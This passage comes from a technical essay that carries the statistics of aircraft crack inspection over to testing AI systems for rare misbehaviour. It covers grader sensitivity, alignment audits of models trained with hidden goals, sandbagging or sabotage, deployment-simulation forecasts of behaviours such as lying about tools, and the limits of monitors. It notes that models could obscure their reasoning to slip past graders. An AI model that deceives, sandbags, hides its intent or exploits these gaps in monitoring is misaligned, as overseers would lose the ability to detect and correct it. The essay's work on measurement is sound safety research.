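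Engineers also use a90/95 to set the interval between inspections. Suppose a90/95 is 2.2 mm, a crack becomes critical at 10 mm, and growth from one size to the other takes 8,000 flights. An inspection may miss a crack just under 2.2 mm, and if the next inspection comes 8,000 flights later, the crack may already be critical. Engineers therefore shorten the interval, commonly by half to 4,000 flights, so that inspectors get another chance to find the crack when it is larger and easier to detect.

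An error in the detectable size makes the inspection interval wrong too. Suppose the smallest detectable crack is actually 3 mm long. In a common approximation for metals, a crack's growth per flight is proportional to its length raised to the power 1.5. A 3 mm crack would reach 10 mm in about 5,800 flights instead of 8,000. Inspections every 4,000 flights would still include one before failure, but inspections every 7,000 flights would not.

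### The errors in NASA's standard flaw sizes

For metal parts whose fracture could be catastrophic, NASA requires inspections to find flaws of the critical size with 90% probability and 95% confidence. An inspector can demonstrate this ability, for example with the 29-flaw test. Designers can instead use a table of larger "standard" flaw sizes, which NASA expects most trained inspectors to be able to find, so inspectors don't need to demonstrate it individually. Most of NASA's designs for human spaceflight use the table.

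*A Survey of NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)*, by NASA engineers Parker, Koshti and colleagues (2022), traced the table's history. Some values came from a 1973 study for the Space Shuttle, and others from undocumented engineering judgement or uncited data. The 1973 study tried to find a90/95/95, the flaw size at which 95% of inspectors would each meet the 90/95 requirement. The survey found that most of the sizes in the table do not meet that definition.

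*NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2023), by the same team, describes the study's faults. The study was large for its time, with 420 fatigue cracks in 164 aluminium specimens and five to seven inspectors for each inspection method. But the makers etched the specimens with chemicals after growing the cracks, and they reported that many cracks were then visible to the eye. Etching is normal before penetrant testing but not before radiography or eddy current testing, so the results for those two may be too good. There were also no unflawed specimens, so nobody could measure false calls.

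The analysis was also flawed because it grouped cracks of different sizes until a group had enough hits to meet the 90/95 requirement. It then credited the inspector with the smallest size in the group, even though hits on larger cracks had helped meet the requirement. For one eddy current inspector, the depths in a single group ran from 0.017 to 0.178 inches.

For example, suppose a group has 24 cracks so deep that nobody misses them and five shallow ones that the inspector finds 70% of the time. He has a 17% chance of finding all 29, and he would then wrongly get credit for a POD of 90% at the shallow size. With a sound test, he would get that credit at most 5% of the time.

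Parker and colleagues reanalysed the 1973 data with the methods of MIL-HDBK-1823A. For radiography, they expressed flaw size as crack depth divided by metal thickness. The average a90/95 of the seven inspectors rose from 61% to 70%, and the standard size rose from 70% to 83%. The 1973 sizes for ultrasonic and eddy current testing were also generally too small. The size for penetrant testing was not, because a square-root error in 1973 had made it larger.

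The team knows of no failure in about 50 years that anyone has attributed to the standard sizes. This is weak evidence that the sizes were right, because designers assume a crack in the worst place and orientation, and the other margins in a design may have covered any error in the sizes. A record without failures also can't show how often inspectors missed cracks that never grew.

For new standard sizes, Parker and colleagues recommend testing at least ten inspectors who represent the people doing the real work. A full POD study gives each inspector's a90/95, and the standard size is the one that 90% of inspectors are expected to find at the 90/95 level. Parker and colleagues also recommend a false-call rate of at most 1%, at only 50% confidence, and suggest at least 60 unflawed sites for hit/miss methods. By the exact calculation, showing a rate of at most 1% at 50% confidence takes 69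 sites without a false call.

They also recommend that each inspector see the specimens in a different random order, with labels that don't reveal which ones have flaws. Without a time limit, an inspector may spend longer on a specimen than he would on a real part, and so find cracks that he would miss at work.

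## Measuring what the grader and the audit would miss

Inspectors find out how much they miss by examining cracks that someone else has already measured. Testers of language models need the same information, because graders overlook some misbehaviour too. Let s be the grader's sensitivity, which is the fraction of real misbehaviour that it flags. If the misbehaviour rate is p, each test has a probability sp of producing a real case that the grader flags. Over n independent tests,

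chance of at least one flagged real case = 1 − (1 − sp)^n.

This chance reaches 90% when snp is about 2.3, so n tests have a 90% chance of detecting misbehaviour that occurs at a rate of about 2.3/(sn). The formula is equivalent to a POD curve, with the misbehaviour rate in place of the crack size. For a million tests, it gives these chances of detection.

| Misbehaviour rate | Grader with s = 0.8 | Grader with s = 0.1 |
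|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 8% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 55% | 10% |
| 3 in a million | 91% | 26% |
| 10 in a million | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 30 in a million | over 99.9% | 95% |

With one million tests, the stronger grader has a 90% chance of catching misbehavior that occurs 2.9 times in a million. The weaker grader has the same chance only if the misbehavior occurs 23 times in a million, so a tester using it would need eight million tests to do as well.

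Analysts have to estimate the steepness of a POD curve from hits and misses, but here the formula fixes it, so the tester has only s to measure. Whatever s and n are, the rate must rise 22-fold to raise the chance of detection from 10% to 90%. In the earlier example of fatigue cracks, a threefold increase in size was enough.

If a grader catches a share s of failures and flags none in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(sn) instead of 3/n. If nobody has measured s, there is no bound. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that judged the work of transaction agents in real use, and found that it caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. The paper concludes that a reported failure rate of 0% from such a judge can't bound the true rate without independent human data, which is right when s is unknown. If human data showed that s was at least 0.2, a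 test with no flags would give a bound five times as high as with a perfect grader. The paper's figure can't be used as s, because it is a share of failure patterns and s is a share of individual failures.

A grader's average sensitivity can also hide a kind of misbehavior that it always misses. Suppose a grader catches every blatant lie but never notices a subtle kind that makes up a fifth of the known cases. Its measured sensitivity is 0.8. If a new model tells only the subtle kind of lie, the grader's sensitivity is zero, and running more tests with it won't reveal the lies.

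### When most flags are false

A grader also flags some harmless responses. If f is its false-positive rate, then

flagged fraction = sp + f(1 − p),

and solving for p gives

p = (flagged fraction − f) / (s − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. The correction is exact if the tester knows s and f.

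The correction fails in practice when the behaviour is rare. Suppose p is 1 in 100,000, f is 1 in 1,000 and s is 0.8. A million tests contain about 10 real cases, and the grader flags about 8 of them along with about 1,000 harmless responses. The corrected estimate is right if there are exactly 1,008 flags, but the number of flags varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 32, four times the number of real cases flagged. About 40% of such million-test runs would produce fewer than 1,000 flags, making the estimated rate negative.

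The tester doesn't know f, the fraction of harmless responses the grader flags, exactly either. An error of 1% in f, such as 1.01 in 1,000 instead of 1.00, moves the estimate of the misbehavior rate by about 1.25 in 100,000, which is more than the misbehavior rate itself. Measuring f that precisely takes about 10,000 false flags, and so about 10 million responses known to be harmless.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both s and f, and a way of dividing the labelling work between them. For rare behaviours, a standard approximation shows where the uncertainty comes from:

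standard error ≈ √( q(1 − q)/n + f(1 − f)/m₀ + p²s(1 − s)/m₁ ) / (s − f),

where q is the flagged fraction, m₀ is the number of known harmless responses used to measure f, and m₁ is the number of known real cases used to measure s. With n at a million, m₀ at 10,000 and m₁ at 100, the three terms under the root are about 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹³. Nearly all the error comes from f, and the standard error is about 40 in 100,000 for a rate of 1 in 100,000.

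*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when its denominator, s − f, is small. For a grader that flags 10% of real cases and 5% of harmless ones, the division multiplies any error in the numerator by 20.

Reporting the flagged fraction without a correction is no better. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that false positives dominate the error for rare categories, because their share of the error grows as f/p, the false positive rate divided by the true rate. If a grader catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 acceptable outputs, missed cases and false flags cancel when the true rate is about 0.5%. Below that rate the flagged fraction is too high, and at a true rate of 1 in 100,000 it is about 100 times too high. The paper also warns that error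 rates measured on a convenient set of examples may not apply to real traffic, where the hardest cases may be concentrated in certain kinds of content.

### Reading the flags a second time

The usual remedy is for someone to review every flagged response. In the example, that means reviewing 1,008 responses, most of them harmless, which takes 84 hours at five minutes each. If the tester loosened the cutoff so that the grader caught 9.5 of the 10 cases but flagged 1% of harmless responses, the review would grow to about 10,000 responses and 830 hours.

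The reviewer makes mistakes as well. Suppose the reviewer recognises 90% of real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. About 7 real cases and 10 false ones remain, so most confirmed cases are still false. Reading these 17 a third time takes little time and can remove most of the errors. The reviewer's 1% error rate has to be measured on responses that the grader flagged, because these resemble misbehaviour more than ordinary responses do. A reviewer who is nearly perfect on a random sample may do much worse on them.

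Review also can't recover cases the grader missed. The overall sensitivity after both steps is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the upper bound has to use that figure. The unflagged responses contain 2 missed cases in about 999,000, so someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 2% chance of finding one.

Testers therefore have to measure sensitivity on cases known to be real, as inspectors do with cracked specimens. If a grader flags 45 of 50 known cases, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% lower bound of about 80%. The cases can come from past incidents, writers, or a model trained to misbehave, but they may not resemble what the next model does. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that testers can reuse a grader's measured error rates for another model only if they assume the grader performs equally well on both.

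That assumption can fail even if nobody changes the grader. For behaviours such as lying about tools, OpenAI's graders read the model's private reasoning as well as its answer. Williams and colleagues define the category "fabricated facts" as presenting something as true when the reasoning indicates that it isn't. They caution that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intent, which would lower the grader's sensitivity and therefore the reported misbehaviour rate.

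### Audits of models with planted behaviours

A grader checks for a behaviour that someone has already described. In an audit, people or AI agents search a model for problems that nobody has described yet. To measure how much an audit misses, researchers train a model to have an unwanted behaviour and give the model to auditors without telling them what the behaviour is.

Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes three auditing agents. One looked for a hidden goal in a model trained to keep it secret, and found it in 13% of attempts. When the system ran many of these agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Another agent received a description of a behaviour and wrote a test for it, which told models with and without the behaviour apart in 88% of runs. The third held hundreds of conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted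 behaviours, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. People had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

In a later and much larger experiment, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of the openly available model Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours included flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods for each, which gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. The researchers counted an investigation as successful if any guess matched the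 planted behaviour.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a helper model to write many varied opening texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Averaged over the tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest. All the groups had the same 14 behaviours, so the difference came from how the researchers had trained the models.

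Repeating an audit helps less than the average success rate of 35.5% suggests, because some behaviours are much harder to find than others. The chat-only agent found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs on one group of models. At 1 in 16, another 16 runs would have about a 64% chance of finding the behaviour, compared with 99.9% if every run had an independent 35.5% chance. Someone would still have to pick out the correct guess from 160 guesses.

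A planted behaviour may also be too weak to count as a flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that each of their models showed its behaviour more than the original Llama did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set a stricter, preregistered standard for versions of the models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B. Each model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B did. Of the 13 models, 7 passed. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, there may have been little to find.

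All the AuditBench models had a planted behaviour, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) included harmless models, but it studied a different problem, in which a customer uses a developer's training service to remove a model's safeguards. An agent that could read the customer's training data and compare the model before and after training audited eight harmful and five harmless models 20 times each, giving a risk score from 0 to 10 each time. With its full set of tools and a cutoff that allowed false alarms in 1% of audits of harmless models, the agent detected the harmful models in 56.2% of audits. With no false alarms allowed, the detection rate fell to 6.2%. There were only 100 audits of harmless models, so the difference between the two rates depends on about one false alarm.

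The task was harder still when one team tried to fool the other. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute and others to detect sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities during a test. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, and gave the harmless ones odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate a detection rate from so few models and one team of auditors.

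In January 2026, Anthropic researchers reported a better result for the kind of audit they run before a release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic, but not to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. With so few models, these results are compatible with a sensitivity as low as 37% and a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

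None of these experiments measured how the chance of detecting a behaviour changes as the behaviour becomes rarer. The researchers varied the behaviours, the training and the tools, but they didn't plant the same behaviour at rates of one in 100, one in 10,000 and one in a million and record how often auditors found it. Most of the planted behaviours appear readily once someone asks the right kind of question, so the results mainly measure how well auditors guess what to ask.

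### What the calculator case shows

There is one published test of an audit on a behaviour that nobody planted. GPT-5.1 was the first model to show calculator hacking, or passing off a calculation as a web search. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, built from conversations with an earlier model, and found that the audit would have revealed the behaviour before release. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic across the GPT-5 series.

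Williams and colleagues call this "limited positive evidence", because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. One success in one attempt is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 5%. The choice of case also favours the audit, since researchers can run a retrospective test only on behaviours that somebody noticed, and those are likely to be easier to notice than the ones still unknown. A simulation can also bring out a behaviour less often than real use does. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, but the actual figure was 35.2, so even a perfect reader of the simulated conversations would have found few cases.

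Planted transcripts would be a stronger test of OpenAI's assumption that its audit notices anything that appears ten times in 700,000 conversations. A tester could hide ten examples of an invented misbehaviour among that many real conversations, run the audit, and do this for 29 different misbehaviours. An audit that found all 29 would pass the inspectors' 29-out-of-29 test. The misbehaviours must be different because the results of planting the same one 29 times would not be independent.

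### Where the comparison with metal inspection breaks down

Several practices carry over from metal inspection: measuring sensitivity on known flaws, mixing in unflawed specimens to count false alarms, not telling inspectors which specimens are flawed, and stating a bound instead of a best guess. But a longer crack is easier to see in a single look, whereas a more common misbehaviour gives the grader more cases without making each one easier to recognise. Testers can therefore find lower rates by running more tests, whereas looking at the same crack again doesn't help an inspector find smaller ones.

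For a grader, the nearest thing to crack size is how blatant a case is, but blatancy has no unit of measurement and doesn't show how dangerous the case is. Large cracks are easier to find and more likely to break the part, so the cracks that inspectors miss tend to be less urgent. A subtle lie is harder to find than a crude one and may do more damage because the user believes it, so an audit that catches every blatant case may still miss the worst ones.

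Planted behaviours are also less reliable test specimens than laboratory fatigue cracks. Those cracks grow by much the same process as cracks in service, though the etched specimens of 1973 show that preparation can make them too easy to see. Planted behaviours come from narrow training that may leave traces, and Sheshadri and colleagues think this could make them easier to find than problems that develop more diffusely. Anthropic also warns that its planted behaviours may be unrepresentative. Some planted behaviours can instead be unrealistically hard to find. Taylor and colleagues trained sandbagging into their models directly, which left no reasoning about it for the auditors to read, and they suggest that sandbagging that arises by accident may be easier to detect. Nobody yet knows whether a given hit rate is too high or too low, or by how much.

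A missed crack is in only one part of one aircraft, so inspectors who miss one crack in ten still get most cracked parts out of service. But every user gets the same model, so an audit with a 90% chance of finding a behaviour has a 10% chance of leaving all of them unprotected. Having a single model does help with testing, because the developer can test the model it will release and doesn't have to allow for differences like those between aircraft parts.

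Engineers can also use a law of crack growth to time the next inspection, but no such law exists for misbehaviour. The rate can change on the day a developer connects a model to a new tool, or when users start asking for something different. Testers can keep measuring after release, as OpenAI does, but any misbehaviour they find in real traffic has already happened to a user, whereas a crack found at the next inspection hasn't yet broken anything.

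## Sampling inputs that resemble deployment

The bounds so far apply to real use only if the test queries are a random sample of what users will send. Most safety tests instead use prompts chosen because they are hard. For example, the main content-safety scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) come from real conversations that OpenAI's existing models were not yet handling well. OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic.

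To convert a failure rate on difficult prompts into a misbehaviour rate in deployment, a tester would have to know what share of real queries resemble those prompts and how often the model fails on the rest. The figures that Williams and colleagues give for GPT-5.4 show that there is no fixed conversion factor.

| Category | Failures on difficult prompts | Failures per 100,000 real responses | Difficult-prompt rate divided by real rate |
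|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | none |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | none |

On the difficult prompts, GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content a third as often as harassment, but in real use it did so nearly twice as often as harassment. Williams and colleagues tried to predict each category's rate in real use from its rate on the difficult prompts, by fitting a line to the logarithms of the two rates for the three previous releases. For non-violent wrongdoing, this method predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 responses, a sixteenth of the real rate.

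Difficult prompts also come from the failures of older models, so they are unlikely to reveal a fault that only the new model has. They are still useful for testing whether a determined user could make a model fail.

### Replaying conversations with the new model

OpenAI's alternative, deployment simulation, has five steps.

1. The developer draws user messages at random from recent traffic. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discards the rest. The part it keeps is called a prefix.
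2. The candidate model writes the next response to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. The developer fixes a grader prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and counts the flagged responses. The flagged fraction is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compares the two rates.

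This is plain sampling from inputs that closely resemble future ones. Because the prefixes come from ordinary use, the model also has few clues that it is being tested. The resemblance is imperfect because the old model wrote the earlier answers in each conversation. If a new model flatters users a little more with every turn, the replay will show only how the new model responds to a conversation the old model had. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates in preliminary experiments.

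Fixing the graders in advance stops the developer from adjusting the measurement after seeing the result. But a match between the forecast and the result shows only that the developer predicted the flagged fraction correctly, because a grader that misses real misbehavior before release will also miss it afterward.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They used conversations with the previous model to forecast how often GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 categories. Eleven categories cover disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine include lying about tools and claiming to work in the background.

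The simplest test of a forecast is whether it gets the direction of change right. Among disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Across all categories with changes that large, the simulation was right 84% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair to the difficult prompts because three of their six misses were for extremism, where every model scored 0.0% and the scores therefore could not predict a direction. Counting those three as half right would raise the difficult prompts' accuracy to about 65%. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

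Forecasting the rates themselves is harder. Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Almost any sensible forecast would correlate well, though, because some categories are over a hundred times as common as others in every release. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published figures is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

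The researchers therefore scored the simulation and both baselines by how improbable each forecast made the observed number of failures. They had registered this test in advance, but the forecasts went through three versions. The first dates from 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. After seeing the results, they found and corrected two errors in the baseline figures. The p-value is the probability of an advantage at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

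| Version of the GPT-5.4 forecasts | p-value against difficult prompts | p-value against "nothing will change" |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| 20 April, before seeing the results | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| Corrected after seeing the results | 0.047 | 0.66 |

In the final version, the simulation beat the difficult prompts but not the forecast of no change. Williams and colleagues say that the 0.047 should not count as confirmatory because they made the last corrections after seeing the outcome. It is also based on only nine categories. The forecasts made before the release had no clear advantage over either baseline.

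A few categories account for most of the result against "nothing will change". The rates below are per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
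| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which a developer relying on the old rates would have missed. But it also forecast that fabricated facts would halve, and they became more common. The simulation was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. A developer can't use this pattern to decide which forecast to trust, because it doesn't know before release which categories will change.

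OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5 and says the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. That is accurate enough to warn of a large increase in a common fault, and OpenAI first used the method this way, including early forecasts in the GPT-5.4 system card mainly to check for regressions. It estimated that 46.6 of every 100,000 responses would break its harassment policy, and expected the real figure to be lower because other safeguards act on top of the model. Williams and colleagues later measured 63.4. Part of the gap may come from changes to the pipeline in between. OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-5.5 by having it answer recent GPT-5.4 conversations.

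### Why the forecasts missed

The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, which chance can't explain. If the simulation used about 200,000 prefixes, the size of the GPT-5.2 sample, the forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three cases, and the real rate would have produced about 70.

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because users send the new model different inputs than they sent the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 had its own traffic and then replayed that traffic with GPT-5.4. Because the replay used GPT-5.4's own inputs, any remaining difference from the real rate came from the environment. The difference between this replay and the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's prefixes, came from the change in inputs.

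The two errors multiply, so they can partly cancel. If the simulated environment halves the rate and the older prefixes raise it by half, the forecast is 75% of the real rate, which is closer than it would be with either error alone. For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the live product. They have since fixed this, but their paper includes no later ChatGPT release to show how much the fix helped.

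A developer can look for environment errors before release by replaying the current model's conversations with the current model, whose real rates are known. If simulated GPT-5.2 hacked the calculator far less often than the real GPT-5.2, the forecast for GPT-5.4 would probably be too low as well. The change in inputs is harder to check because the new model's conversations do not exist yet. Using more recent prefixes should help, since the GPT-5.2 sample ended on 31 January, nearly six weeks before the researchers began measuring GPT-5.4.

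### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

Replaying a chat takes little more than its text. Replaying a coding agent's run is harder because the agent also reads files, runs programs and sends network requests, and each result affects what it does next. One run can involve hundreds of these tool calls. The developer can seldom restore every file and server to its earlier state, and an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

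Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model write the tools' replies. They tried this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent, and gave the simulating model four aids:

- the record of the original run, so that it could return the real reply if the candidate made the same call;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands;
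- a searchable database of earlier tool calls and their replies;
- read-only access to network services.

To test realism, they gave GPT-5.4 the real ending of a run and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without any of the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, about what guessing would give.

A simulation can pass this test and still give the wrong rate for something rare. Williams and colleagues report that unexpected tool failures often lead a model to misbehave, so a simulator that left out a server error occurring once in 10,000 calls would look realistic but make the agent seem safer than it is. Comparing misbehaviour rates directly is more informative. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's coding runs with GPT-5.4, the simulated and real rates agreed to just about within the error bars. Replaying them with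 GPT-5.5 produced more misbehaviour in most categories. But the simulator is least reliable when the candidate takes a different path from the old model, because the record of the original run then helps less, and new kinds of misbehaviour are likely to occur on such paths.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside the company can't replay private traffic, so Williams and colleagues tested whether they could use WildChat instead, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last response in 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would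 misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll, two of the researchers, extended the test to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% were within a factor of 11. Given WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, although the conversations were older than the behaviour. Forecast errors were about 37 times larger for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agents' work than for the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting, so they give a model few chances to misreport its work on a long task.

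Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. One would expect the reasoning to matter most in that category, because the final answer may contain no sign of the doubt.

Measuring these errors required OpenAI's real traffic for comparison. An outsider who replays WildChat with another company's model can estimate a rate but can't tell how far off it is. The errors could also be larger for that model, because WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's models.

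### Oversampling the risky traffic

At the scale of these experiments, deployment simulation can't measure very rare misbehaviour, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could use stratified sampling, which means dividing the traffic into groups, or strata, and testing more heavily where failures are likely. The tester then corrects for the uneven sampling by weighting each stratum's failure rate by its share of real traffic:

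misbehaviour rate = (share of stratum 1 × failure rate in stratum 1) + (share of stratum 2 × failure rate in stratum 2) + …

Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 conversations, and a classifier can pick out a risky 0.1% of traffic that contains 90% of the failures. The failure rate is then 0.9% in the risky traffic and about one in a million elsewhere. A million tests spread evenly over all traffic would find about 10 failures and estimate the overall failure rate with a relative error of about 32%. Putting half of the tests in the risky traffic would find about 4,500 failures and reduce the relative error to about 14%, which would take five million tests with even sampling. Putting only about 9% of the tests in the risky traffic would reduce the error further, to 11%, because nearly all of the remaining error comes from the ordinary traffic.

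Social media companies already use this approach to estimate how often users see content that breaks the rules. For some types of violation, Meta samples more heavily in contexts where a violation is more likely. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) gives an example of how to correct for such oversampling. It examined add-on packages for AI agents and deliberately oversampled those with bundled scripts and rare vulnerabilities. In the sample, 38.7% of the packages were vulnerable. Reweighting lowered the estimate to 27.3%, close to the 26.1% that an automated detector found in the full collection.

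A tester can give every item its own chance of selection instead of using separate strata. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The chance of drawing an item is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, plus a small constant that keeps every item selectable. Compared with sampling by views alone, the risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

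Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulated population where 0.5% of items broke the rules, Dobi and colleagues found that weighting by the score made the confidence interval about 46% narrower than with no score. Weighting by the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself, and so wider than with no score. With the fourth power, a violation with a low score has a tiny chance of selection, and if it is selected, it must represent a huge number of similar items. The estimate then depends on whether a few such items happen to be in the sample.

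### Why oversampling doesn't lower a zero-failure bound

If the tester sees failures, a poor classifier makes the reweighted estimate less precise, but the estimate is still right on average. The classifier's quality matters much more when the tester sees no failures.

Suppose the tester again runs a million tests, half on the riskiest 0.1% of traffic and half on the rest, and the model never fails. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate in each stratum is 3/500,000, or 6 in a million. The risky stratum is only 0.1% of traffic, so it can add at most 6 in a billion to the overall rate. But the other 99.9% could be failing 6 times in a million, so the bound on the overall rate is 6 in a million, twice what a million tests sampled at random from all traffic would have given.

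Without further assumptions, the overall bound is lowest when each stratum gets tests in proportion to its share of traffic. All the failures could be in the stratum with the fewest tests relative to its share, so the bound is 3 times the largest value of (share of traffic / number of tests), and a proportional split makes that value as small as possible.

The bound improves only if the tester can argue that ordinary traffic is safer than risky traffic. Suppose the tester has good reason to believe that the failure rate in ordinary traffic is at most a hundredth of the rate in risky traffic. Finding no failures in the risky stratum then limits the failure rate in both, and the overall bound falls from 6 in a million to about 6.5 in 100 million, a ninetyfold improvement that comes entirely from the assumption.

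Checking where known failures occurred can support such an assumption. If 100 independent past failures were all in the stratum that the classifier labels risky, the 95% upper bound on the share of failures elsewhere is about 3%. If that bound also holds for the new model, the risky stratum contains at least 97% of its failures, and the overall rate is at most 6.2 in a billion. The classifier's record on past failures plays the same role as grader sensitivity does in grading. It also has the same weakness, because the record includes only failures of older models that somebody noticed.

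The method also needs far more traffic than it tests. To collect 500,000 different conversations from the riskiest 0.1%, the developer has to run the classifier on 500 million. Reusing a smaller number would not give independent tests. OpenAI's LASER tool uses simple classifiers together with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating. It can make the search more efficient, but the developer still has to know what a risky conversation looks like. A classifier trained to find requests for weapons or abuse would probably have put the conversations that led to calculator hacking in the safe stratum, because asking for a calculation isn't dangerous.

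## Importance sampling over a model's responses

A tester can see more failures by oversampling risky conversations, without changing the model. The tester can also alter the model so that it misbehaves often, sample responses from the altered version, and correct for the alteration. Statisticians call this importance sampling and the altered version the proposal. The correction for each response is its importance weight, which is its probability under the target model (the one the developer will release) divided by its probability under the proposal.

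The method estimates the elicitation probability of one fixed query. It suits failures that depend on chance, like the slip model's. It doesn't help with the trigger model, where the difficulty is finding the right query. Wu and Hilton use the same arithmetic to look for rare triggers, but they alter the distribution of inputs instead of the model.

### How the estimate works

Let p(x) be the probability that the target gives response x to the query, and q(x) the probability that the proposal gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the response is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The elicitation probability is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all possible responses. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

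Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

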